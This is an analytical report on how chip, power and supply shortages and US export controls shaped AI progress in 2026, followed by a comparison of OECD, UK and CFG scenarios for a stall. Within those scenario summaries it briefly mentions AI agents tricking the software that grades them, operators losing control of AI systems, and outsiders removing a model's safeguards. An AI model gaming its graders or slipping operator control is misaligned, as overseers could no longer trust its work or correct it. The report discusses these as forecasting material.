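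The way people use AI changed faster than the supply of chips grew. Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second with a large open-weight model if requests were 8,000 tokens long. That was more than enough for estimated demand of 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. For requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents that read many files, the chips could produce only 500 million. To write each new token, a chip has to read its stored record of everything that came before, so a long request needs far more hardware than a short one. A company can therefore run out of compute when requests get longer, even if its number of users stays the same.

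The same analysis found that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, although the demand figure relies on rough proxies such as Google's token counts. In February, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). Even 1 per cent a day would compound to 38-fold in a year, so his remark is better read as a sign of alarm inside Google than as a measurement.

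The shortages slowed research less than deployment, at least at Google. *Supply chain issues ‘a choke point’ for AI development*, in Financial Express, reports an early 2026 CNBC interview with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He said shortages were constraining "a lot of the deployment", but said of research, "It does constrain a little bit", because researchers need many chips to test a new idea at a scale large enough to see whether it works. Google designs its own AI chips and owns more compute than any other company, so researchers elsewhere may have felt the shortage more. This is also one executive's impression, and he gave no figures to support it.

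### Local opposition and the grid

Some data centres were late for reasons unrelated to chip supply. Many residents fear that data centres will raise their electricity bills, and by one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American projects in 2025. That figure includes projects that will merely open later, so it overstates the compute that was lost. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Such a ban would stop even a cluster the size of the 27-megawatt one that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. The governor vetoed the bill, but more than ten other states were considering similar measures.

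Grid connections cause delays even where nobody objects. Before connecting a large campus, the grid operator must check that its lines and power stations can supply enough electricity. When many developers apply together, the operator must also study their combined effect, and may find that it needs new transmission lines. Texas's pause on grid approvals for data centres is a political limit at this stage, and it can hold up a project that already has its land, money and chips. Officials can end the pause by decision, but a memory shortage lasts until someone builds a factory.

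In the spring, Ivan Chiam of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. By October, research firms at an industry forum were also naming power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles, according to *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026). They still saw investment in American data centres accelerating. SK hynix was more optimistic about electricity, and expected the power that cloud companies had secured to more than double in 2027.

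### The Hormuz crisis as a supply shock

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. This cut off about 20 per cent of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most AI processors and memory, get 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas, nearly all of it imported by ship.

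Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April during an uncertain ceasefire, assessed what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

| Part of the supply chain | What could disrupt it | Risk | Importance for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy and helium shortages | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the US | Energy prices | Low | High |
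| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy prices | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks and political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas revenue | High | Medium to high |

Chip factories received a low rating because they spend little on energy compared with what they earn. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, or roughly 3 per cent of its revenue. If its electricity price had risen by about 70 per cent, as gas prices in Europe and Asia had, the extra cost would have been about 2 per cent of revenue, while its operating margin exceeds 50 per cent. Even a tenfold increase would have left it profitable. The same reasoning applies to helium, since a maker of AI chips can outbid most other users. A physical shortage of electricity would be more dangerous than a high price, but Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South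 Korea to ration other industries first.

Planned data centres were more exposed, because a 10 to 20 per cent increase in total costs could make some of them unprofitable. American sites were largely safe. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't bid up the domestic price.

Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (2026), published two weeks later, was more pessimistic. It found that disrupted supplies of helium, bromine and energy were having short-term effects on production. Epoch AI had not considered bromine and admitted that it might have missed other inputs. But any damage to chip production was too small or too brief to show in the later totals. DRAM shipments were still growing in the third quarter, and new computing capacity was more than doubling each year.

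The effect on funding is harder to trace. Gulf investors had reportedly committed up to $300 billion to AI, and the war reduced the oil income funding those commitments. The Middle East Institute judged that the war had strained Gulf governments' finances but would not make them abandon their AI plans. The Information pointed to a less direct risk that higher oil prices would raise inflation, which tends to make borrowing more expensive. Neither risk stopped the AI boom, and analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending for 2026 rose by half between January and July.

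The crisis is a weak test of what a larger shock would do. Helium and gas have other suppliers and make up a tiny part of a chip's cost, so rich buyers could find replacements. If TSMC's factories were lost, no one could replace them by paying more.

### Why frontier models kept improving

Frontier capability did not visibly slow in 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about its earlier rate. Anthropic's models improved faster than before, according to METR's investigation, although the company had been throttling its users since March. Hassabis's remark about research suggests that progress might have been faster with more chips, but nobody can observe that.

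Frontier developers were also the buyers best able to get chips. In April, Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with nearly a fifth due by the end of the year. The same week, it said Google would invest $40 billion to help meet its computing needs. Smaller companies had no such partners, so measuring the shortage by frontier models alone misses many of the people it hurt.

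Much of the effect on training may not have appeared yet, because the frontier models of 2026 mostly reflect how many chips factories could make in 2025. A manufacturer makes the processor for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and the chip often takes another three to six months to go into use. A processor made in January 2026 would therefore go into use between August and November. A six-month training run would then produce a model between February and May 2027.

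The larger problem is that supply was growing. In the example below, a developer has 100 units of compute and divides them equally between research and users. Over a year, user demand grows tenfold, from 50 units to 500.

| | Supply triples | Supply stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 300 | 100 |
| Research | 150 | 50 |
| Users | 150 | 50 |
| Demand from users that goes unmet | 70 per cent | 90 per cent |

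Users would complain of shortages whether the developer's supply of compute tripled or stayed flat, and rents and memory prices would rise either way. But if supply tripled, its researchers would have three times as much compute as before. The developer was in roughly this position in 2026. With flat supply, its researchers would have no more compute than the year before. The developer could double their share by shutting off every user, but only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

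## Chinese developers under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment on AI development with limited hardware. Chinese companies have trained their models with far less compute than their American rivals, yet their best models have usually stayed less than a year behind. A worldwide limit would probably slow progress more, since Chinese developers could still get some restricted chips and learn from rivals who had plenty of them.

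### The rules in late 2026

Nvidia responded to the first restrictions by making a weaker chip, the H800, that fell just below the performance limits. When the US government barred the H800 in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. According to estimates cited by Epoch AI, about a million Nvidia GPUs, mostly of these two types, reached China legally in 2024. US rules still bar exports of the newer Blackwell generation.

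In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to chips outside China. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need export licences for advanced chips from 19 November. The new rules also cover foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The leading Chinese models of 2026 all predate the change, so they can't be used to judge its effect.

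### The gap in compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two analysts' estimates of China's AI computing capacity. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The other started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million. The second method involves more guesswork, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents of American-designed chips by the end of 2025, so China's total is very roughly a seventh as large.

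The gap between individual companies is wider. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Final training runs differ by a similar factor or more. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
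|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored within two points of GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. It was released less than six months after GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of the training compute.

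### Doing more with each chip

A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by dividing most of its parameters among many small sub-networks, called experts, and sending each token to only a few. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its 2026 models, describes a large version called V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the first phase of training took about

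6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

With every parameter active, the model would have taken 33 times as much compute, over half of what Grok 4 took. The real saving is less than 33-fold, because a model that used all its parameters would probably perform better.

At 30 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could complete this run in about 38 days. China has far more chips than that, so a shortage probably hurts its developers more when they run experiments and serve users than when they train a final model.

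Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic but not memory use, since any expert may be needed for the next token. DeepSeek therefore stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. If all 1.6 trillion parameters took 4 bits each, they would occupy 0.8 terabytes and fit in the memory of six H200 chips, compared with 23 chips at 16 bits. Existing chips multiply these 4-bit parameters no faster than 8-bit ones, so the gain in speed requires new hardware.

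Long requests also need a lot of memory for the model's record of earlier tokens. DeepSeek shrinks this record in two ways. Some layers merge each small group of tokens into one entry, score the entries for relevance and use only the highest-scoring ones. Other layers merge much larger groups but use every entry. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

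For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, and its record of the text takes up a tenth of the memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that reduces memory use further by storing the main part of the record as 4-bit numbers. These savings are largest for coding agents that read many files, a use that strained the supply of compute in 2026.

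DeepSeek also reduced the time that chips spend waiting for one another. Its software divides the experts into groups, so that chips can calculate with one group while the data for the next are still arriving. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that lacked the technique. For each token sent to an expert, the chips perform 6hd operations and transfer 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert. The transfer causes no delay as long as

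operations per second ÷ bytes per second ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

In V4-Pro, 2d is 6,144, so a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second needs a link of about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster link adds little. Developers with slower links between chips can use this kind of calculation to estimate how much speed they lose.

### Chinese-made chips

DeepSeek tested the same technique on Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, a fifth of the number of GPUs Nvidia legally delivered to China that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, only some of them for Ascend chips. Memory is probably a tighter limit, because all three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are outside China and Chinese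 production is only beginning to expand.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek uses its own models as teachers, first training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. A single student then writes its own answers, and training shifts the probability it gives each possible next word towards the specialists' probabilities.

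A company can also train its model on the outputs of a competitor's model, a method called distillation. This is cheaper than doing the research independently, because the competitor has already paid for it. But the new model can't learn from answers that the competitor's model refuses to give. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is much weaker at exploiting software flaws than its other results would predict. The evidence is indirect, and outsiders can't tell how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from a competitor's outputs.

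### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the lag depend on the test used. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of recent Chinese models with those of earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4-Pro in five fields.

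| Test | Models that trail | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| Same scores, stricter definition of catching up | Best open-weight models | 6 |
| British cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| DeepSeek's own reasoning tests | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 to 6 |
| US tests in five fields | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 |

The four-month figure comes from a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. For the six-month figure, the open-weight model had to have a strictly higher score.

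Developers' choice of benchmarks also makes the gap look smaller. V4-Pro was about as good as American models two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's, which include unpublished ones, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. It also notes that American companies don't always release their best models. A lag of six to eight months in general capability therefore seems more likely than a lag of four.

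Kimi K3 briefly seemed to have closed the gap. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broad ranking of text models, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*

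A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap in cyber skills between K3 and the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 also failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20. These preliminary results cover only one field, but they count against the claim that China had caught up in every field. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in cyber skills, lagged by six to seven months.

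### Ways around the controls

Chinese developers have had more compute than export controls were meant to allow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of that, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In one case, dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports, US prosecutors say smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies.

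Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected rented capacity to reach a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which would mean their hardware was scarce but not outdated.

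A ban on new chip sales takes years to have its full effect because developers can keep using the chips they bought before it. According to the Institute for Progress, developers have used each generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years.

Smuggling and renting worked because factories elsewhere were producing more chips every year. If world production had stopped growing, Chinese buyers could have gained chips only by taking them from someone else. China's compute also kept growing under the controls. The compute used for DeepSeek's final training runs grew about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro.

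Followers can also see which methods have worked for the leaders, so they should need fewer experiments. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies, including OpenAI, are too few for a firm conclusion. In a worldwide stall, the leading developers would have nobody ahead of them to learn from, so the short Chinese lag is weak evidence of how fast those leaders could progress with fixed hardware.

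### Efficiency under scarcity

DeepSeek's record in 2025 is better evidence on that question. Between V3 and V3.2, training compute rose only 27 per cent in about 11 months, but the company's ECI score rose by 13 points. When the index began, a 13-point gain corresponded to a time horizon about six times as long. A developer can evidently improve its models a great deal for about a year while using little more compute in its final training runs.

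Much of that gain probably came from teaching models to reason before answering, a method OpenAI had already shown to work. Reasoning also makes each answer longer and more expensive. The training figures leave out DeepSeek's experiments, which may have used much more compute than in the year before. The 13-point gain therefore shows how quickly a follower can improve with a proven idea, which is probably faster than a leader could improve without one.

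It is less clear that scarcity made Chinese developers unusually efficient. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 146 on the ECI, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, trained with nearly the same amount of compute, scored 141. But the margins of error overlap, and tuning for public benchmarks could explain part of the difference.

Price comparisons are also mixed. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid about $0.28 for V4-Pro at DeepSeek's list prices. But when CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar overall ability, V4-Pro cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more, depending on the benchmark. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to the compute used.

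DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American developers can use them with far more chips than DeepSeek has. If the world's supply of compute stopped growing, developers who had already adopted these methods could not gain from them a second time.

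## How governments and institutes have described a stall

The OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), the UK Government Office for Science, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG, a European think tank) have each published a set of scenarios that includes a future in which AI progress slows or stops. A shortage of compute is only one of the many causes they describe. In most of these scenarios frontier models keep improving, so progress slows rather than stalls.

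### The OECD's four futures

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), an OECD working paper by Hamish Hobbs, Dexter Docherty and colleagues, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. The team considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities. They based the scenarios on evidence available up to October 2025 and interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A larger expert group commented on the drafts. The paper does not represent the OECD's official views.

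In "Progress Stalls", frontier models hardly improve after 2025. Larger models may stop bringing gains, developers may be unable to add compute or data, or investors may pull out. Government policy or public caution could also halt development. Nobody invents anything as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Companies still refine their products, and more people use them, but the AI of 2030 still makes up facts, loses track of long tasks and needs detailed instructions.

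In "Progress Slows", researchers have used up the easy improvements, but models keep getting better. By 2030 they are useful assistants for well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, though they remain poor at learning new skills after release.

The OECD team scored each scenario on nine abilities, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the stall scenario, language, creativity, vision and knowledge stay at 3, while problem solving, social interaction, physical manipulation, robotic intelligence and the ability to judge one's own reasoning stay at 2. In the slowdown scenario, only four of the nine scores rise, each by one level. The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, about a year before the stall scenario begins.

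The team also estimated time horizons at 50 per cent success for seven types of task.

| Type of task | Best in 2025 | 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 12 hours | 1 day | Over a month |
| Mathematics problems | 2 hours | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 2.3 hours | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without human help | 1.6 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours |
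| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

For the stall, the team doubled the 2025 figures and apparently rounded down, since twice 137 minutes of software work is 4 hours 34 minutes. For the slowdown, it assumed each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. If one doubling takes seven months, the next takes about nine, then twelve, then fifteen. In this scenario, the length of computer-use tasks still grows about 100-fold in five years.

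The OECD paper also includes two partial stalls. In one, AI gets better at coding and mathematics but fails to apply those skills elsewhere. In the other, it gets better at checking its own work, so it can carry out simple computer tasks alone, but it remains weak at solving new problems. An organisation could therefore see AI improve rapidly in one department and hardly at all in another.

The team gives two reasons to doubt a complete halt. Researchers have regularly found important new methods and will probably find more by 2030. Larger models and more reasoning training are also likely to bring some improvement, even if the gains are smaller than expected.

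### How the date changes the level

The stall described in the OECD paper can no longer happen. METR's record for software tasks was about five hours by January 2026, above the 4 hours 34 minutes at which progress stops in the paper's scenario. By February, when the OECD published the paper, the record was about 12 hours. A stall that began now would leave much more capable models in use than the paper describes.

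The level for "Progress Slows" is harder to check. The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, so its days have 24 hours, and two days of software work means about 48 hours, or six eight-hour working days. If the 12-hour record of February 2026 doubled every four months, it would have reached 48 hours around October. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it has not shown that any model has passed this level.

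The OECD team recognises that AI could keep advancing quickly until 2027 and then plateau. The table shows how much the plateau's starting date would matter, beginning from 12 hours in February 2026. The faster rate is close to recent estimates, and the slower one is the rate the OECD team used.

| Stall begins | Time horizon if it doubles every 4 months | Time horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
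|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| February 2027 | 96 hours | 39 hours |
| February 2028 | 768 hours | 129 hours |

The longest of these, 768 hours, is more than four months of full-time work. A company planning for a stall therefore has to decide which models it would be left with. If it uses the OECD's description of a stall, it will assume that AI fails at most software tasks longer than half a day, and may assign people work that AI can already do.

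### Two British slowdowns

The Government Office for Science published its second set of scenarios in June 2026. It kept the method of its 2023 set but treated the effect on jobs and the spread of AI as separate uncertainties, raising the total from five to six. It also moved limits on compute and data into the uncertainty about capability. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Progress slows in two of the scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier".

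| Uncertainty | What a score of 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and model access | Many companies and countries compete, and open-weight models match closed ones | 3 | 5 |
| Security | AI acts as intended, and misuse is less frequent and severe | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | Businesses use AI throughout their work and give it wide autonomy | 1 | 3 |
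| Labour displacement | AI mainly replaces workers | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 |

A capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than in 2026, so neither scenario is a stall. In both, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and works as well as a competent assistant on well-defined tasks. People remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work.

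In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on compute, model design and training data for specialised work. A market correction in 2028 reduces credit and British business investment. Many start-ups collapse, but large technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession. The correction comes before the slowdown, so it can't be a result of it. It could be one of the causes, since companies with less investment would buy fewer chips, but the office does not make that connection.

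In the Slow Burn scenario, public opposition, legal risk and unreliable systems limit the use of AI. Job losses mostly affect junior and routine roles in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy. Cyberattacks are common, but defenders generally keep up.

In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts supply chains and reduces the supply of compute. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which need less compute and have almost caught up with the best closed ones. The shift lowers the value of the frontier companies in 2028 and sets off a wider market correction. Companies in exposed sectors lay off junior staff and some managers. Attackers use AI to automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators sometimes lose control of AI systems altogether. Outside the United States and Europe, most countries depend on Chinese AI.

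The Government Office for Science describes the AI in its slowdown scenarios as completing tasks that take an expert days. That capability level fits the dates only if it refers to reliable work. Even at one doubling every seven months, a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent success in February 2026 would reach about 350 hours, or two months' work, by the end of 2028. The OECD team estimates that horizons at 80 per cent success are five to ten times shorter, which gives 35 to 70 hours, or roughly four to nine working days.

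Slow Burn is less convincing about compute. In it, a shortage slows frontier progress, yet businesses have all the compute they need to run AI. In 2026, by contrast, companies rationed their customers' use while their best models kept improving. Low demand could explain why users have enough compute in Slow Burn, but developers could then move the spare chips to research. Open Frontier fits 2026 better because its shortage also limits how much businesses use the best models.

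Open Frontier has a different weakness, because the conflict that cuts off the leading developers' chips would also affect many of their followers. If the leaders stopped improving the best closed models, followers could catch up by copying what already works, but only if they already had enough chips or a supply that the conflict did not reach. The Government Office for Science itself says that slower progress might not narrow the gap.

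Both scenarios include an outlook to 2040. After Slow Burn, the economic effect of AI could remain modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s, or grow as organisations learn to use it. The slowdown could also end abruptly if researchers found a model design that depended less on scale, and institutions that had grown used to slow progress might be unprepared. After Open Frontier, the office expects AI to add to economic growth throughout the 2030s and to replace more workers. In either case, it thinks slower progress could make another country more likely to overtake the United States.

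### CFG's Plateau

CFG's *The future of AI* describes a stall in a scenario called "Plateau". Developers run out of good training text, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose interest as a trade war and an economic downturn make data centres harder to fund. By late 2026 the best models have almost stopped improving, but developers still make smaller models that run on phones and laptops.

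In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt to restart progress, using five times the compute of any earlier public model. The scenario has two endings. In one, "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash and start-ups close or turn to consulting, but people keep using the models they have. Most workers have time to adapt, and large organisations defend themselves well against a rise in cybercrime. Investors cautiously return during 2028.

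In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt works. Another company soon releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, and outsiders remove its safeguards. Hackers use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open release of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This ending is about a breakthrough after a short plateau, so it offers little information about a long stall. The ban would miss some capable models, since the first phase of training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro took only about a tenth of that compute.

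CFG finished the scenarios in April 2025, and most of what Plateau describes for 2026 has not happened. Investment kept rising, and frontier models kept improving. In Plateau, talk of an AI arms race has faded by late 2026, but the US government tightened its controls on Chinese access to AI chips in November 2026. CFG was right that coding agents would become routine in software teams. Progress could still stall later for the reasons Plateau gives, but at a higher level of capability.

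To build its scenarios, CFG listed 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

Chip shortages and a Chinese move against Taiwan were on the longer list, but CFG left both out of the final nine. It reasoned that they matter mainly through their effects on other factors, such as whether AI can automate research. Leaving them out keeps the number of scenarios manageable, but the set can't show how a shortage of a few years would differ from the loss of Taiwan's factories.

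### Where the scenarios differ

| | OECD: Progress Stalls | UK: Slow Burn | UK: Open Frontier | CFG: A bright winter | CFG: Decentralised mayhem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Limits of methods, compute, data or funding | Limits of compute, model design and data | Conflict disrupts chip supply | Lack of data, unreliable agents, lost funding | Same, followed by a breakthrough |
| Start | Soon after 2025 | After 2028 | After 2028 | 2026 | 2026, ending in 2027 |
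| Capability | Four-hour software tasks | Competent assistant; expert tasks that take days | Same as Slow Burn | Good specialised tools, unreliable agents | Reliable agents that anyone can run |
| Market | Not covered | Correction in 2028, mostly over by 2030 | Frontier companies lose value in 2028 | Crash in 2027, recovery from 2028 | New boom, then demand for cyber defence |
| Jobs | Not covered | Losses mainly in junior roles | Layoffs of junior staff and some managers | Gradual adjustment | Not covered |
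| Security | Not covered | Defenders generally keep up | Attackers usually ahead | Large organisations well defended | Wave of automated hacking |
| Geopolitics | Not covered | US lead may narrow | Rival US and Chinese blocs | Trade war, but no AI arms race | Powers tolerate attacks on rivals |

In the OECD's "Progress Slows" scenario, the slowdown would also begin after 2025, but AI would be able to do two-day software tasks by 2030. The OECD paper covers only what AI can do, so anyone planning for jobs or security would need to combine it with other sources.

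CFG and the Government Office for Science disagree about rivalry between the United States and China. CFG discarded every combination in which an AI arms race happens without automated AI research, because it thought governments would lose interest if progress were slow. In the Office's Open Frontier scenario, AI has not fully automated AI research, yet the two countries lead hostile blocs and fight over chips. The new American controls of November 2026 show that governments will compete over chips before research is fully automated. It is unclear whether they would compete as hard if frontier models had stopped improving.

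The three sets are also less independent than they look, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Both the OECD team and the Government Office for Science relied on METR's time horizons, and the office thanks a Hamish Hobbs, presumably the OECD paper's main author, for his advice. CFG combined uncertainties using the same method as the British government and cites the government's earlier scenarios in support.

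### Aircraft, antibiotics and AI winters

The OECD team compares the AI stall it describes to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag increases sharply near the speed of sound, so flying faster became too expensive for ordinary travel. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from the 1970s, but only the richest customers of a few airlines could afford it.

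Air travel itself kept growing. Airlines carried roughly 100 million passengers in 1960 and more than 4 billion in 2019, as aircraft became larger, safer and cheaper to run. Similarly, AI could spread through the economy for decades after the best models stopped improving. But air travel's growth depended on falling costs. If a chip shortage caused the stall, running AI could become more expensive, at least for a time, and fewer people might use it.

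The team uses antibiotics as its example of a slowdown. Researchers discovered many new ones between the 1940s and 1960s, then fewer as they exhausted the easy discoveries. The comparison fits algorithms better than compute, because researchers ran short of workable ideas, not equipment. Bacteria also become resistant, so existing antibiotics become less effective and need replacing. AI models don't lose effectiveness in this way, though their knowledge becomes dated and attackers may learn to get around their safeguards.

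The paper also gives an analogue for each of the other scenarios. Moore's law represents continued progress, and the falling cost of DNA sequencing represents acceleration. The team chose each example to illustrate a scenario it had already described, so the examples aren't evidence of which scenario is most likely.

Earlier "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, are closer in subject but had different causes. The first began in the mid-1970s, after governments in Britain and the United States cut funding for research that had fallen short of its promises. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies stopped buying expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, and the costly computers built to run them. Ordinary computers kept getting faster and cheaper during both winters, which later helped researchers revive neural networks, an old idea that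 had needed more data and computing power.

In a compute-limited stall, researchers could not count on such rapid growth in hardware. But AI had few paying customers in the earlier winters, whereas Anthropic alone now earns tens of billions of dollars a year. Developers with large sales could keep paying for research even if investors left, unless competition forced prices down to the cost of running the models.

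### Plausible and likely futures

Scenario writers call a future plausible when they can describe it without contradiction and find no strong reason to rule it out. This standard is low, so two plausible futures can have very different probabilities. The OECD paper treats four scenarios equally, but this does not mean each has a 25 per cent chance.

The interviews are the closest thing to evidence of likelihood in the three sets. The nine experts expected AI in 2030 to match "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues", though some thought a halt was possible and others thought AI might surpass people. The experts had little confidence in their predictions, and the OECD team chose them for their knowledge, not to represent the whole field. The interviews also took place before the frontier models of 2026.

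The number of bad outcomes isn't evidence of how likely they are, either. CFG left out futures in which people use powerful open-weight models without large-scale harm, even though it considered them plausible, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. This is a reasonable way to choose what to prepare for, but readers could easily conclude that open-weight models usually lead to disaster.

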